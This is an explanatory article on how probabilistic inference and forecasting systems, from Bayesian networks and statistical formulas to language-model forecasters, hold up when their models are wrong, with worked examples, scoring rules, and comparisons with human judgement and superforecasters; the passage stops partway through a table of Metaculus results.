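# Robustness of probabilistic inference and forecasting systems to wrong models in open-ended settings

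## What a probabilistic inference system is and when its model is wrong

A probabilistic inference system is a procedure or program that takes a model and some evidence and returns probabilities for unknown quantities or future events. Hospital planners, intelligence analysts and investment firms use such systems. The alternative is unaided judgement, in which a person estimates probabilities without a formal model or inference software.

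The model is a simplified description of how the evidence arises. This description can be almost complete for a roulette wheel, but for an epidemic or an election it will omit some variable that matters and will be wrong somewhere. Whether the probabilities are still worth using depends on where the model is wrong and by how much.

### From evidence to probabilities

Most of the theory rests on Bayes' rule. It combines a prior (the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence) with a likelihood (the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true) to give a posterior, the probability after the evidence:

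P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

*BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020) teaches Bayes' rule with a drug-testing problem. One swimmer in a hundred takes a banned drug. The test comes back positive for 95% of the swimmers who take the drug and 2% of those who don't. Out of 10,000 swimmers, 100 take the drug and 95 of them test positive, while 9,900 don't take it and 198 of them test positive. So 95 of the 293 swimmers who test positive took the drug, which is 32%. If a second sample from the same swimmer also tests positive, and the two tests err independently, the probability that the swimmer took the drug rises to 96%.

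The same calculation is quicker with odds. The prior odds of cheating are 1 to 99, and each positive result multiplies them by 0.95/0.02, or 47.5.

A laboratory might instead ask, after the first positive, how likely the second sample is to test positive. It doesn't know whether the swimmer cheated, so it averages over both possibilities: 0.324 × 0.95 + 0.676 × 0.02, or about 32%. This is a posterior predictive distribution, the probabilities a fitted model gives to new data once it has averaged over whatever remains uncertain. When the unknown is a continuous parameter θ, the average becomes an integral, which *A Conceptual Introduction to Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods* (2019) explains as the expected likelihood of the new data under the posterior:

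p(new data | data) = ∫ p(new data | θ) p(θ | data) dθ

Forecasts are predictions of this sort, and a fault in either factor under the integral passes straight into them.

### Three kinds of system

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each arrow marks a direct dependence, and each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that point to it. The user enters the available evidence, and the software updates the probabilities of the other variables. Anyone can read the diagram and object to it. In the swimmer's case, the obvious objection is that a rare but permitted medication also triggers the test. Nicholson and colleagues include a variable for this medication, and once the doctor confirms that the swimmer took it, the probability of cheating drops from 96% to 49%. A network without that variable would have stayed at 96%,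 even though all its calculations were correct.

A fitted statistical model is a family of probability distributions whose parameters someone estimates from data. A simple example is a model of a coin with an unknown bias, where each flip depends only on the bias. The modeller may write such a model as a probabilistic program, which is code that simulates the process and marks the observed values. As van de Meent, Paige and colleagues (2018) explain in *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming*, the software then does the inference automatically, so the modeller can change the model without writing a new algorithm. Fitted models can also be very large. In *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*, Lemaitre and Lessler (2026) trained a neural network called Influpaint on flu seasons laid out as images, with weeks on one axis and places on the other. Nobody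 can interpret its parameters by reading them, but anyone can generate thousands of seasons from it and check whether they look like real ones.

An AI forecaster is a system built on one or more language models that researches a question and returns a probability. The system in *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) runs several agents that each search the news and estimate the probability. A supervising agent looks for points where the agents disagree, searches again to settle them and gives a combined estimate. A statistical correction then moves that estimate away from 50%, because language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%.

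This kind of system has a written procedure but no written model. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that such agents typically weigh the evidence in prose and then attach a number without calculating it from that evidence. The numbers may not even come from a consistent implicit model. For *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked fifteen language models about the next day's return on a stock, with each question in a separate session. In one especially bad case, the model gave a probability of 40.00% to one range of returns, 38.33% to the adjoining range, and 81.67% to the two ranges together, although the first two figures add up to 78.33%. No probability distribution fits all three answers, so someone betting against them could guarantee a profit whatever the stock did. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% of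 the amount staked for the most consistent model to 20% for the least. Adding a news headline about the company made the most consistent model's answers less consistent.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) traces inconsistent forecasts to the way people query these systems, asking about one event at a time with nothing to tie related answers together. Consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate, and Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster can be perfectly consistent while being certain of something absurd.

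One remedy is to make the system show how it calculates its forecast. Cao and colleagues require the agent to compute a base probability from a quantitative model where one exists, and then to list each further consideration with a multiplier for the odds. For example, a base probability of 40% (odds of 0.67) with multipliers of 1.5 and 0.8 gives odds of 0.8, or 44%. Forecasts on the prediction market Polymarket improved, and a critic can dispute individual multipliers. But the multipliers are still the language model's guesses, and multiplying them is correct only if the considerations are independent given the outcome.

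### What counts as a wrong model

*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) gives the definition most statisticians would recognise. A model is correctly specified, or well-specified, if some setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data; otherwise it is misspecified. The coin model is well-specified for any coin, however biased, as long as the flips are independent. If each flip tends to repeat the last one, no value of the bias can reproduce that pattern, so the model is misspecified even if it estimates the bias accurately.

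*Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Kelly, Warne and colleagues, 2025) counts the collection and processing of data as part of the data-generating process. A perfect model of an epidemic can therefore be a misspecified model of the epidemic's statistics.

In Bernardo and Smith's (1994) terms, a problem is M-closed if the true process is among the models under consideration, although nobody knows which one it is, and M-open if it is not. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, use M-open more narrowly, for cases where nobody can write the true model down, and add an "M-complete" case in which somebody could but prefers simpler models for convenience. Kelly and colleagues distinguish only between a true process inside the set of models and one outside it. This distinction matters because the standard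 arguments that Bayesian updating is the best possible procedure, and that it converges on the truth as data accumulate, apply to the M-closed case.

### Five faults

Suppose that every week a state health department forecasts flu admissions to its hospitals a month ahead. Its model represents each season as a curve that rises to one peak and then falls, with random scatter around the curve. The parameters are the speed of the rise and the date and height of the peak. The forecast can go wrong in five ways, and the usual advice to collect more data helps much more with some than with others.

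| Fault | In the admissions forecast | Does more data of the same kind cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong structure or likelihood | The curve has one peak, and real seasons sometimes have two | Generally no |
| Wrong prior | The department starts out nearly sure that the season will be mild | Usually yes |
| Wrong inputs | Hospitals report late, so the latest counts are too low | No, if new reports arrive just as late |
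| Distribution shift | The parameters come from seasons before a change in behaviour or testing | No, though data from after the change can |
| Missing outcome | The department lists the viruses that might fill its beds, and the one that does is new | No |

The contrast between the top two rows comes from Jewson. In models with a fixed number of parameters, the influence of the prior shrinks as the sample grows, while the effect of a wrong likelihood generally remains. Data from more seasons will help estimate the best single-peaked curve more precisely, but won't give it a second peak.

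Data usually outweighs a wrong prior, but there are exceptions. Data can never correct a prior that gives the truth a probability of exactly zero, because zero times anything is zero. Priors also keep their influence when the question is which of several models to believe. Yao and colleagues give the example of a parameter that almost certainly lies between −1 and 1. Widening its prior from a scale of 10 to 100 or 1,000 hardly changes the estimate, but it cuts the posterior probability of the whole model by a factor of about 10 or 100, respectively. Data may also be scarce. Lemaitre and Lessler had twenty observed flu trajectories and added 1,240 simulated ones to fill out the training set. With so little data, a department could retire its model before the observations outweighed the prior.

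Some definitions of misspecification also cover a bad prior. *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (2025) defines misspecification as any mismatch between the true distribution of the data and the model's predictions averaged over the prior. By this definition, the model of the department that is too sure of a mild winter is misspecified, even though it can be well specified by Jewson's definition, which concerns only the likelihood.

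Wrong inputs are easy to overlook because corrected figures tend to replace them. Lemaitre and Lessler ran Influpaint retrospectively on finalised counts for the 2023–24 season, and its 50% and 90% intervals contained the true number of admissions 48% and 85% of the time. For the forecasts they submitted during that season, which used unrevised data, the rates were 29% and 72%. Late reporting doesn't explain the whole gap, since the submitted forecasts also came from an earlier version of the method. But a department that looked only at the retrospective test would have expected much more reliable intervals than it got. If the modeller includes the reporting delay in the likelihood, the fault becomes one of model structure, and the delay can be estimated from pairs of first and final reports.

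Distribution shift is a change between the conditions in which a model was fitted and those in which it is used. The model may have been well specified for the original conditions. Lemaitre and Lessler remark that statistical time-series methods can be brittle when the underlying process shifts and are of limited use against a novel pathogen. A novel pathogen is also the clearest example of an outcome missing from a model. If the probabilities of the listed viruses add up to one, the unlisted virus has a probability of zero, and every update only moves probability among the wrong candidates.

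### What makes a setting open-ended

In an open-ended setting, nobody can list all the relevant variables, causes or outcomes in advance. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes such settings as having no natural limit on the variables and dependencies that could matter. The paper studies predictions about sports matches, where injuries, weather, a quarrel in the team or new equipment might decide the result. For one experiment, the researchers asked ordinary people to supply considerations that would change their predictions. A fixed model can reason only about the variables it contains, so it cannot use information about anything else.

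A model can be misspecified without the problem being M-open. For example, a model of a loaded die can be misspecified even though all six outcomes are known, and a patient modeller could repair it. In an open-ended setting, the repairs have no obvious end, because a problem that looks closed can turn out not to be, as the drug test did when the doctor mentioned the medication.

Wong and colleagues propose building a new model for each question. A language model picks out the considerations that seem relevant and writes a small probabilistic program containing them, which people can read. Standard software then does the inference. These programs matched human judgements better than language models answering directly. This match is evidence about how people think, but people may well leave out the same things the program leaves out.

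### Scoring the forecasts

Nobody can inspect the true process, so the practical test of a system is its track record. A system is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so events given 70% should happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone is a weak test, because a forecaster who gave the long-run frequency of rising admissions every week would be well calibrated but would never indicate which weeks were more likely to see a rise. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore reports calibration separately from refinement, which measures how well forecasts distinguish events that happen from those that don't.

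The equivalent measure for ranges is coverage, the share of cases in which a stated interval contains the true value. *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of disease forecasting, calls a model overconfident when coverage falls below the stated level and underconfident when it rises above. Influpaint's live forecasts for 2024–25 had the smallest average error of 36 models in the US government's flu forecasting challenge, but its 50% intervals contained the true value 15% of the time, and its 90% intervals 53%. The central estimates would have served a hospital well that winter, but a hospital that staffed its wards to the top of the 90% interval would have been short-staffed in some weeks.

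The Brier score and the log score measure how well stated probabilities match outcomes. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over questions, and lower is better. The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and higher is better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, negate the log score so that lower is better, and published figures use both conventions.

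Both scores are strictly proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score only by stating the probability they believe. For the Brier score, someone who believes the probability is q but states p has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q.

Here are four weekly forecasts that admissions will rise, scored with natural logarithms:

| Week | Stated probability of a rise | What happened | Brier score | Log score |
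|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | Rise | (0.90 − 1)² = 0.01 | ln 0.90 = −0.105 |
| 2 | 0.70 | Rise | (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 | ln 0.70 = −0.357 |
| 3 | 0.60 | No rise | (0.60 − 0)² = 0.36 | ln 0.40 = −0.916 |
| 4 | 0.20 | No rise | (0.20 − 0)² = 0.04 | ln 0.80 = −0.223 |
| Average | | | 0.125 | −0.400 |

Forecasting 50% every week would have earned a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of −0.693, so these forecasts did better on both, though four weeks are far too few to judge calibration. If the third forecast had been 92% instead of 60%, the Brier average would be 0.247, still slightly better than constant 50% forecasts, but the log average would be −0.803, clearly worse. Waghmare and Ziegel warn that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently however much data there is, so the choice of score should depend on how much harm a confident mistake would do. At 100% in week 3, the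 Brier average would be 0.285 and the log score minus infinity. A system that leaves an outcome off its list also risks a log score of minus infinity, because it has given that outcome a probability of zero.

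## Choosing between a formal model and unaided judgement

A formal model is worth using only if it gives better answers than the person who would otherwise make the estimate. The simplest test uses a case where the model is right, because any advantage then comes from better reasoning alone. Psychologists have run such tests with puzzles that have one correct answer. They have also compared people with formulas on real predictions, such as students' grades, where the formula is at best roughly right.

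### Two errors that a network avoids

People can misjudge probabilities even when they have every relevant number. One common error involves explaining away, in which learning of one cause makes another less likely. Suppose a lamp turns on if either of two coins lands heads. Seeing the lamp lit makes heads more likely for each coin. Learning that the second coin landed heads then makes heads on the first less likely again, because the second coin is enough to explain the light.

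Liefgreen, Tešić and Lagnado (2018), in *Explaining away*, gave people this puzzle with coin A landing heads 20% of the time and coin B 10%. There are four possible results:

| Coin A | Coin B | Probability | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | On |
| Heads | Tails | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | On |
| Tails | Heads | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | On |
| Tails | Tails | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | Off |

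A lit lamp rules out the bottom row. The other rows add up to 0.28, and those where coin A shows heads add up to 0.20, so the probability of heads on coin A rises from 20% to 71%. If we then learn that coin B landed heads, only the first and third rows remain. They add up to 0.10, and the one where coin A shows heads has probability 0.02, so the probability of heads on coin A falls back to 20%. A Bayesian network with an arrow from each coin to the lamp does this elimination automatically.

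The 47 people who worked on this version lowered their estimate for coin A by 14 percentage points on average, when they should have lowered it by 51. When they learned instead that coin A had landed tails, which leaves coin B as the only explanation, they gave coin B an average 78% chance of having landed heads, when the correct answer is 100%.

The wording may explain some of this. Liefgreen and colleagues suspect that many participants thought the questions were about the coins' built-in bias, which a lamp can't change, and 38% of this group kept the starting figures. But some people who realised that the probabilities should rise still gave 50% for both coins, or 66% for one and 33% for the other. Those who gave the second answer split 100% between the coins, as if the coins could not both have landed heads.

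The other error concerns dependent evidence. In a puzzle from *Integrating dependent evidence* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2018), there is a 50% chance that sabotage caused a plane crash. Two experts, Bailey and Campbell, examine the site, and each is wrong 20% of the time. One report of sabotage multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4, which gives a probability of 80%. Two independent reports multiply the odds by 16, which gives 94%.

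Now suppose Bailey read Campbell's report first. In the researchers' example, a correct report from Campbell halves Bailey's error rate to 10% and a wrong one doubles it to 40%. If there was sabotage, both experts report it with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If there wasn't, both wrongly report it with probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The odds are 9 to 1, so the probability of sabotage is 90%. In a network, an arrow from Campbell's report to Bailey's represents this influence, and the modeller has to enter Bailey's error rate for each case. Leaving the arrow out would count part of Campbell's evidence twice.

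Dependence can also strengthen the evidence. If only Bailey's report of sabotage is available, it reflects some of what Campbell found, so the probability of sabotage is 84% instead of 80%. If Campbell reports no sabotage and Bailey, having read that, still reports sabotage, the probability is 60%. If the two experts had disagreed independently, it would be 50%.

Pilditch and colleagues asked 200 people how much they thought Campbell's report would change Bailey's error rate, and built a separate network from each person's answers. They then asked whether sabotage had more support when Bailey had read the report, when Bailey hadn't, or in neither case. When both experts reported sabotage, 46% of people gave the answer that followed from their own figures. When there was only one report, or the two conflicted, about 35% did, which is no better than choosing at random. People's intuitions therefore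 disagreed with their own assumptions, as well as with the researchers'. *Shared Evidence* similarly found that when several reports rested on the same evidence, people updated their beliefs without allowing for the overlap.

### The BARD experiments

The drug-testing problem about the swimmer comes from the training course for BARD, a program that guides beginners through building a Bayesian network. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded BARD hoping to get better-reasoned intelligence reports. Two experiments tested whether BARD helps, and each included one problem built around explaining away and another built around dependent evidence.

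Cruz, Desai and colleagues (2020), in *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, tested individuals in a laboratory over two days. Some used the software without its group features, while the others had general advice on reasoning with probabilities and a blank Word document. Everyone had two and a half hours for each of three problems. On the questions the problems explicitly asked, people with the software earned 48% of the marks and people without it 20%. The gap was 1.62 times the standard deviation of scores in the group without the software.

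*Individuals vs. BARD* (2020) tested the full system over five weeks. Teams built their networks using a version of the Delphi method, in which members first work alone, then see one another's anonymous answers and revise their own. The comparison group worked individually in Google's office software, because that resembled how intelligence analysts normally work. This group also learned pen-and-paper methods that could, in principle, solve every problem exactly.

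| | Cruz and colleagues | *Individuals vs. BARD* |
|---|---|---|
| With the software | 29 individuals | 25 teams of 6 to 9 |
| Without it | 30 individuals | 58 individuals |
| Initial training | 3.5 hours with the software, 1.5 without | At least twice as long with the software |
| Share of all marks, including explanations | 48% with, 32% without | 41% with, 17% without |
| Effect size on all marks | 0.85 | 1.4 to 2.2, depending on the problem |

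These are large effects, but neither experiment isolates the contribution of the network, because in both, people with the software also had more training. Cruz and colleagues assigned people to groups by the dates they signed up for, which is weaker than randomisation. *Individuals vs. BARD* randomised participants, but it compared teams with individuals and had no teams without the software. About half the participants in each group dropped out before the end.

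The effects were larger in the team experiment because the comparison group did much worse, earning 17% of the marks against 32% in the laboratory. The teams also earned a smaller share of the marks than the individuals in the laboratory had, so the larger effects do not show that teamwork added to the benefit of the network. *Individuals vs. BARD* suggests several possible reasons for the higher laboratory scores, including the setting itself and the cash bonuses for good answers, but still says that working in groups probably helped.

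Markers could also tell the groups apart by the layout of their answers, although nobody told them which layout was which. To check for bias, the researchers in the team experiment put 30 answers into the other group's layout and found no effect on the marks. Both experiments came from the project that developed BARD. IARPA started a larger independent test, but so many volunteers dropped out that it ended early without usable results.

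The more important limit is that the problems supplied the correct probabilities. *Individuals vs. BARD* describes the problems as "ideally suited" to Bayesian networks and compares the software to a calculator, which combines numbers accurately even if they are wrong. Nicholson and colleagues likewise say that their system's complex probabilities will be correct if the elementary ones are. In the plane-crash puzzle, if the experts were wrong 35% of the time, two independent reports of sabotage should raise its probability to 78%, but a network using the 20% error rate would still give 94%. The experiments show that beginners can learn to combine known probabilities much better with a few hours of training. They didn't test whether beginners can estimate those probabilities, which *Individuals vs. BARD* lists among the next things to study.

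### Formulas against experts in real predictions

A university considering an applicant or a parole board considering a prisoner is not given the correct probabilities. The evidence on such cases comes mostly from psychology. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, distinguish the clinical method of combining data about a person, in which someone weighs the data informally, sometimes after talking to colleagues, from the mechanical method, in which a fixed procedure such as an equation produces the prediction. The clinical method is a form of unaided judgement. In these studies, "clinical" covers the judgements of admissions officers as well as doctors.

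Paul Meehl reviewed the early comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports that the studies he reviewed indicated that formulas predicted outcomes such as faculty ratings of graduate students better than supposedly skilled people did.

Later reviews broadly agree. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. It was substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, but clinicians were more accurate in no more than 5% of the 136 studies, according to Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) covered only mental health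 practitioners, using 67 studies from 56 years of research, and found statistical methods "somewhat" more accurate.

Much of this evidence is old, and some is poor. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined existing reviews of how well people and structured tools predict reoffending. Two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious methodological limitations. Many used a legal or administrative decision as a stand-in for someone's judgement instead of measuring it. None of the reviews compared tools and unstructured judgement directly.

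The team therefore planned a new review restricted to direct comparisons. That review, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments…?* (2025), covers 31 studies and 45,673 judgements of risk. The tools' scores predicted both violent offending and offending of any kind better than unstructured judgement did. This is better evidence than the older reviews provide, at least for this task.

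A tool can predict better than people and still be wrong much of the time. Palo Alto University's *What do recent meta analyses reveal…?* reports that, on average, 41% of people rated high risk by violence prediction tools went on to commit a violent offence, while 91% of those rated low risk did not. A judge could put a good deal of trust in a low rating, but would be wrong more often than right if they treated a high rating as a prediction of violence.

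### Why crude formulas do well

The formulas in these studies are often very simple. A linear model multiplies each cue, such as a test score, by a weight and adds up the results. Dawes calls the model "proper" if its weights were chosen to fit past outcomes as closely as possible, and "improper" otherwise. The simplest improper model gives every cue the same weight.

Suppose one applicant to graduate school has a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and another has 680 and 3.7. The two scales aren't comparable, so we first standardise each score by subtracting the average for all applicants and dividing by the standard deviation. If the test has an average of 650 and a standard deviation of 75, and grades have an average of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, adding the standardised scores gives the first applicant 1.33 − 0.80 = 0.53 and the second 0.40 + 0.80 = 1.20. The formula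 therefore ranks the second applicant higher.

Dawes compared several kinds of linear model with human judges on five tasks. The figures are correlations between prediction and outcome, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless:

| Task | Human judges | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric diagnosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
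| First-year grades, judged by students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| First-year grades, judged by students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values the experimenters gave to drawn ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

The "model of the judge" is a linear model that imitates a particular person's predictions. Its only information about the outcomes comes from those predictions, yet it predicted the outcomes more accurately than the judges on all five tasks. The usual explanation is that a formula always gives the same answer to the same inputs, while a person may rate the same file differently depending on what else they have just seen.

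Consistency seems to matter more than the judge's choice of weights. On average, random weights did about as well as weights that imitated the judges, as long as each cue counted in the right direction. Equal weights did better than either.

Weights matter so little because different weightings of the same cues tend to produce similar rankings. If X and Y are uncorrelated cues on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, even though one formula counts Y double and the other counts X double. Adding cues also lets weak ones support each other. Dawes gives the correlation between an equally weighted sum of M standardised cues and the outcome:

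correlation = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_M) / √(M + M(M − 1)r̄)

Each r is the correlation between one cue and the outcome, and r̄ is the average correlation between the cues. For example, if four cues each correlate 0.3 with the outcome and 0.2 with one another, their sum has a correlation of 1.2/√6.4, or about 0.47, with the outcome, compared with 0.3 for any single cue.

Fitted weights are the best possible for the cases used to fit them, but with few cases they partly reflect chance. Dawes reports that fitted weights need 15 or 20 past cases per cue to beat equal weights on new cases. In the table, equal weights beat fitted weights on three of the four tasks that allow the comparison.

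All the linear models in the ellipse task were misspecified. The experimenters calculated each ellipse's value by multiplying its size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs and adding the products, which no linear model can reproduce. The equally weighted model's predictions still had a correlation of 0.97 with the true values, compared with 0.84 for the judgements of people who learned the correct value after every trial. A linear model can tolerate this error because a higher value on any of the three cues always meant a higher total. It would do badly on a cue that raises the outcome in some cases and lowers it in others.

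People are still needed to choose the cues and measure them. In one study that Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded features of each and then rated the overall severity. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a statistical model using the features they had recorded did.

### Objections to the comparison

The most serious objection is that these studies take away the expert's main advantage. Dawes's claim covers cases where the person and the formula use the same inputs, and those inputs can be coded as numbers. A doctor on a ward can notice something that no form records. The studies show that people combine a fixed set of facts badly, but they don't show that people have nothing to add to those facts. Dawes doubts that the extra information helps as much as people expect, and cites a 1954 study for the view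 that an interview reveals little about how an applicant will do. That is a fair warning about interviews, but it doesn't show whether other kinds of information help.

Critics also object to the choice of tasks. Most of the outcomes are short-term and easy to record, such as grades and diagnoses, and formulas might do worse on more important outcomes that take decades to appear. Dawes replies that the critics had 25 years to produce an example and failed. But he also admits that studies of long-term outcomes would mostly be infeasible, which is a good reason why neither side has examples. Researchers can only run these comparisons where someone has listed the variables and recorded the results. Formulas should do well under those conditions, which are missing in open-ended settings.

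Another common complaint is that the studies used the wrong experts. For the psychiatric diagnoses, 5 of 29 clinical psychologists beat a model with equal weights, and none beat the fitted model. Experts came closest to winning in a study where 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time, and linear models that imitated them were right 72% of the time. But after a reanalysis rescaled some badly skewed financial ratios, 72% of the models beat the officers they imitated. Using only the ratio of assets to liabilities gave the right prediction for 80% of the firms. The reanalysis also shows that a formula can lose to people because someone prepared its inputs badly.

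A formula that beats people may still predict poorly. A university dean dismissed a formula's correlation of 0.4, against 0.2 for an admissions committee, saying "twice nothing is nothing." Dawes answered that explaining 16% of the variation in outcomes is better than explaining 4%, and that nobody had shown that any method could predict the remaining 84%. The dean's objection is stronger when the cues barely predict the outcome. *Suicide risk assessment* describes a meta-analysis of 365 studies in which individual risk factors predicted suicide attempts and deaths only marginally better than chance, with no improvement in 50 years. A formula that combines many factors might do better, but its accuracy is still limited by how much information those factors contain about the outcome.

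### When to use a formal model

A formal model is usually the better choice when people can name the main variables, say whether each one raises or lowers the predicted outcome, and record them the same way for every case. New cases should also resemble past ones. The model doesn't have to be exactly right, as the ellipses show. People should still choose the variables.

It makes sense to fit a model's weights to the data when there are 15 or 20 past cases for each variable. Equal weights are safer with fewer cases, and they can work even with no record of outcomes. When Denver's police and their critics disagreed over a new type of bullet, two researchers asked policymakers what the bullet should achieve and asked ballistics experts to rate the candidates on each aim. The policymakers couldn't agree on the relative importance of the aims, so the researchers weighted them equally. The chosen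 bullet was better than the existing one at stopping an attacker and less likely to cause serious injury, and the city council accepted it. Dawes notes that all but eight bullets were clearly inferior to some other bullet, and that any sensible weighting would have picked one of those eight.

A Bayesian network is more useful when the hard part is working out how pieces of evidence affect one another, as when two witnesses have talked to each other. It needs reasonable figures for base rates and error rates. If those figures are uncertain, the user can run the network with both a low and a high value and see whether the decision changes. In the sabotage example, raising the experts' error rate from 20% to 35% doesn't change the decision if the investigator would ground the fleet at any probability above 70%, but it does if the investigator requires 90%.

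Correlation measures how closely a formula's scores rise and fall with the outcomes, so even the formula with the highest correlation may produce scores that can't be read as probabilities. Someone who needs a probability has to check how often the event followed similar scores in the past, and then test that calibration on new cases.

The case for a formal model is much weaker when its variables don't include the decisive fact. A health department can reasonably prefer a formula to its staff's impressions when it forecasts admissions in an ordinary flu season, because it has data from past seasons and knows which signs to watch. With a new virus, it may have neither advantage. The research on clinical prediction then gives little reason to trust the formula and none to trust the staff's impressions.

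## Choosing between AI and human forecasters for open-ended questions

A health department that can't trust a formula or its own staff to forecast a new virus can still pay for a forecast from an AI system or from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. Both can read news about the virus as it arrives. As late as mid-2025, the best human forecasters were clearly ahead. In two public competitions, AI and the best humans now perform about equally well on short-term questions, but people in the field disagree about how far that result applies to the questions a health department would ask.

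### From a question to a probability

Suppose the department asks whether anyone will be admitted to its hospitals because of the virus by the end of March. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) describes Cassi AI's forecasting system. For this question, the system would first write sub-questions and search queries, perhaps about where the virus has spread and how quickly similar viruses crossed borders. It would then retrieve articles and discard those that are old or irrelevant.

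Some systems also choose each new search based on what the last one found. Alur and colleagues tested this on questions that had already resolved. Without search, the Brier score was 0.123. Three queries fixed in advance lowered it to 0.117 with the better of two search providers, and searches the model chose as it went lowered it to 0.114.

Without search, language models have little information about current events. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) gave six models 3,000 questions from Polymarket and no other information. On questions that resolved from mid-2025 on, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, slightly better than the score of about 0.216 from using the overall share of "yes" answers as the probability for every question. The newer Claude models did no better than the older ones, though all four are now about a year old.

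The next step is to repeat the research several times, because a single run may miss a key fact or start from the wrong base rate. Five runs might give the virus probabilities of 4%, 5%, 6%, 8% and 30%, with an average of 10.6% and a median of 6%. Alur and colleagues found that a plain average is hard to beat. When they asked a language model to judge between the forecasts, accuracy fell because it gave too much weight to outliers. Their supervising agent did better by looking up the facts on which the runs disagreed. In this example, it might find that the 30% forecast came from confusing two viruses, and settle on 6%.

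The last step is recalibration. Alur and colleagues use Platt scaling, which adjusts the logarithm of the odds:

log-odds of new forecast = a × log-odds of old forecast + b

If b is zero, the correction raises the odds to the power a, and any a above 1 moves forecasts away from 50%. With a = 1.5, the 6% forecast becomes 1.6%. The correction improves scores on average, but someone has to choose a and b from past questions, so it is riskiest when the new question is unlike the old ones. If the virus does arrive, the log score is −4.14 instead of −2.81.

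*FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) describes simpler bots, run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, that skip most of this. They search the news, answer the same 30-line prompt five times and submit a combined forecast. Such bots used to finish in the top ten of Metaculus' tournaments, but in spring 2026 the best of them came 18th out of 173, so the steps they skip now seem to help. More computation helps too. In all eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much the model reasoned, the one that reasoned more scored higher.

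### Parity on ForecastBench

Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) created *ForecastBench* to measure AI forecasters on a standard set of questions that keeps changing. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the benchmark and compares their forecasts with those it collected from superforecasters.

Half the questions in each round are dataset questions, which a program writes from templates and public data series such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are market questions, taken from Polymarket, Metaculus and similar platforms. The institute thinks market questions are in some ways the better test of human-like skill, because they often call for judgement about one-off events. Dataset questions mostly reward looking up figures and working out base rates, which suits a machine.

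AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the institute's provisional leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. On market questions, Cassi's system had by then become the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast, though only slightly.

The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that several systems had "likely reached parity" with superforecasters on the two kinds of question combined. For Cassi's system, a test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41. If the system and the superforecasters were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in the same direction, 41% of the time. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. All these values are too high to show a difference in accuracy, but they don't rule one out.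 The institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus compares its bots with ten professional forecasters, whom it picks for their past accuracy. It combines the forecasts of the ten best bots into one team forecast, does the same for the professionals, and scores the two teams against each other. For a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the score is:

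100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)

A score of zero means the bots and the professionals tied. If the bots forecast 70% and the professionals 80%, the bots score −13.4 if the event happens and +40.5 if it doesn't, since the ratio of their probabilities is then 30/20.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
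| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
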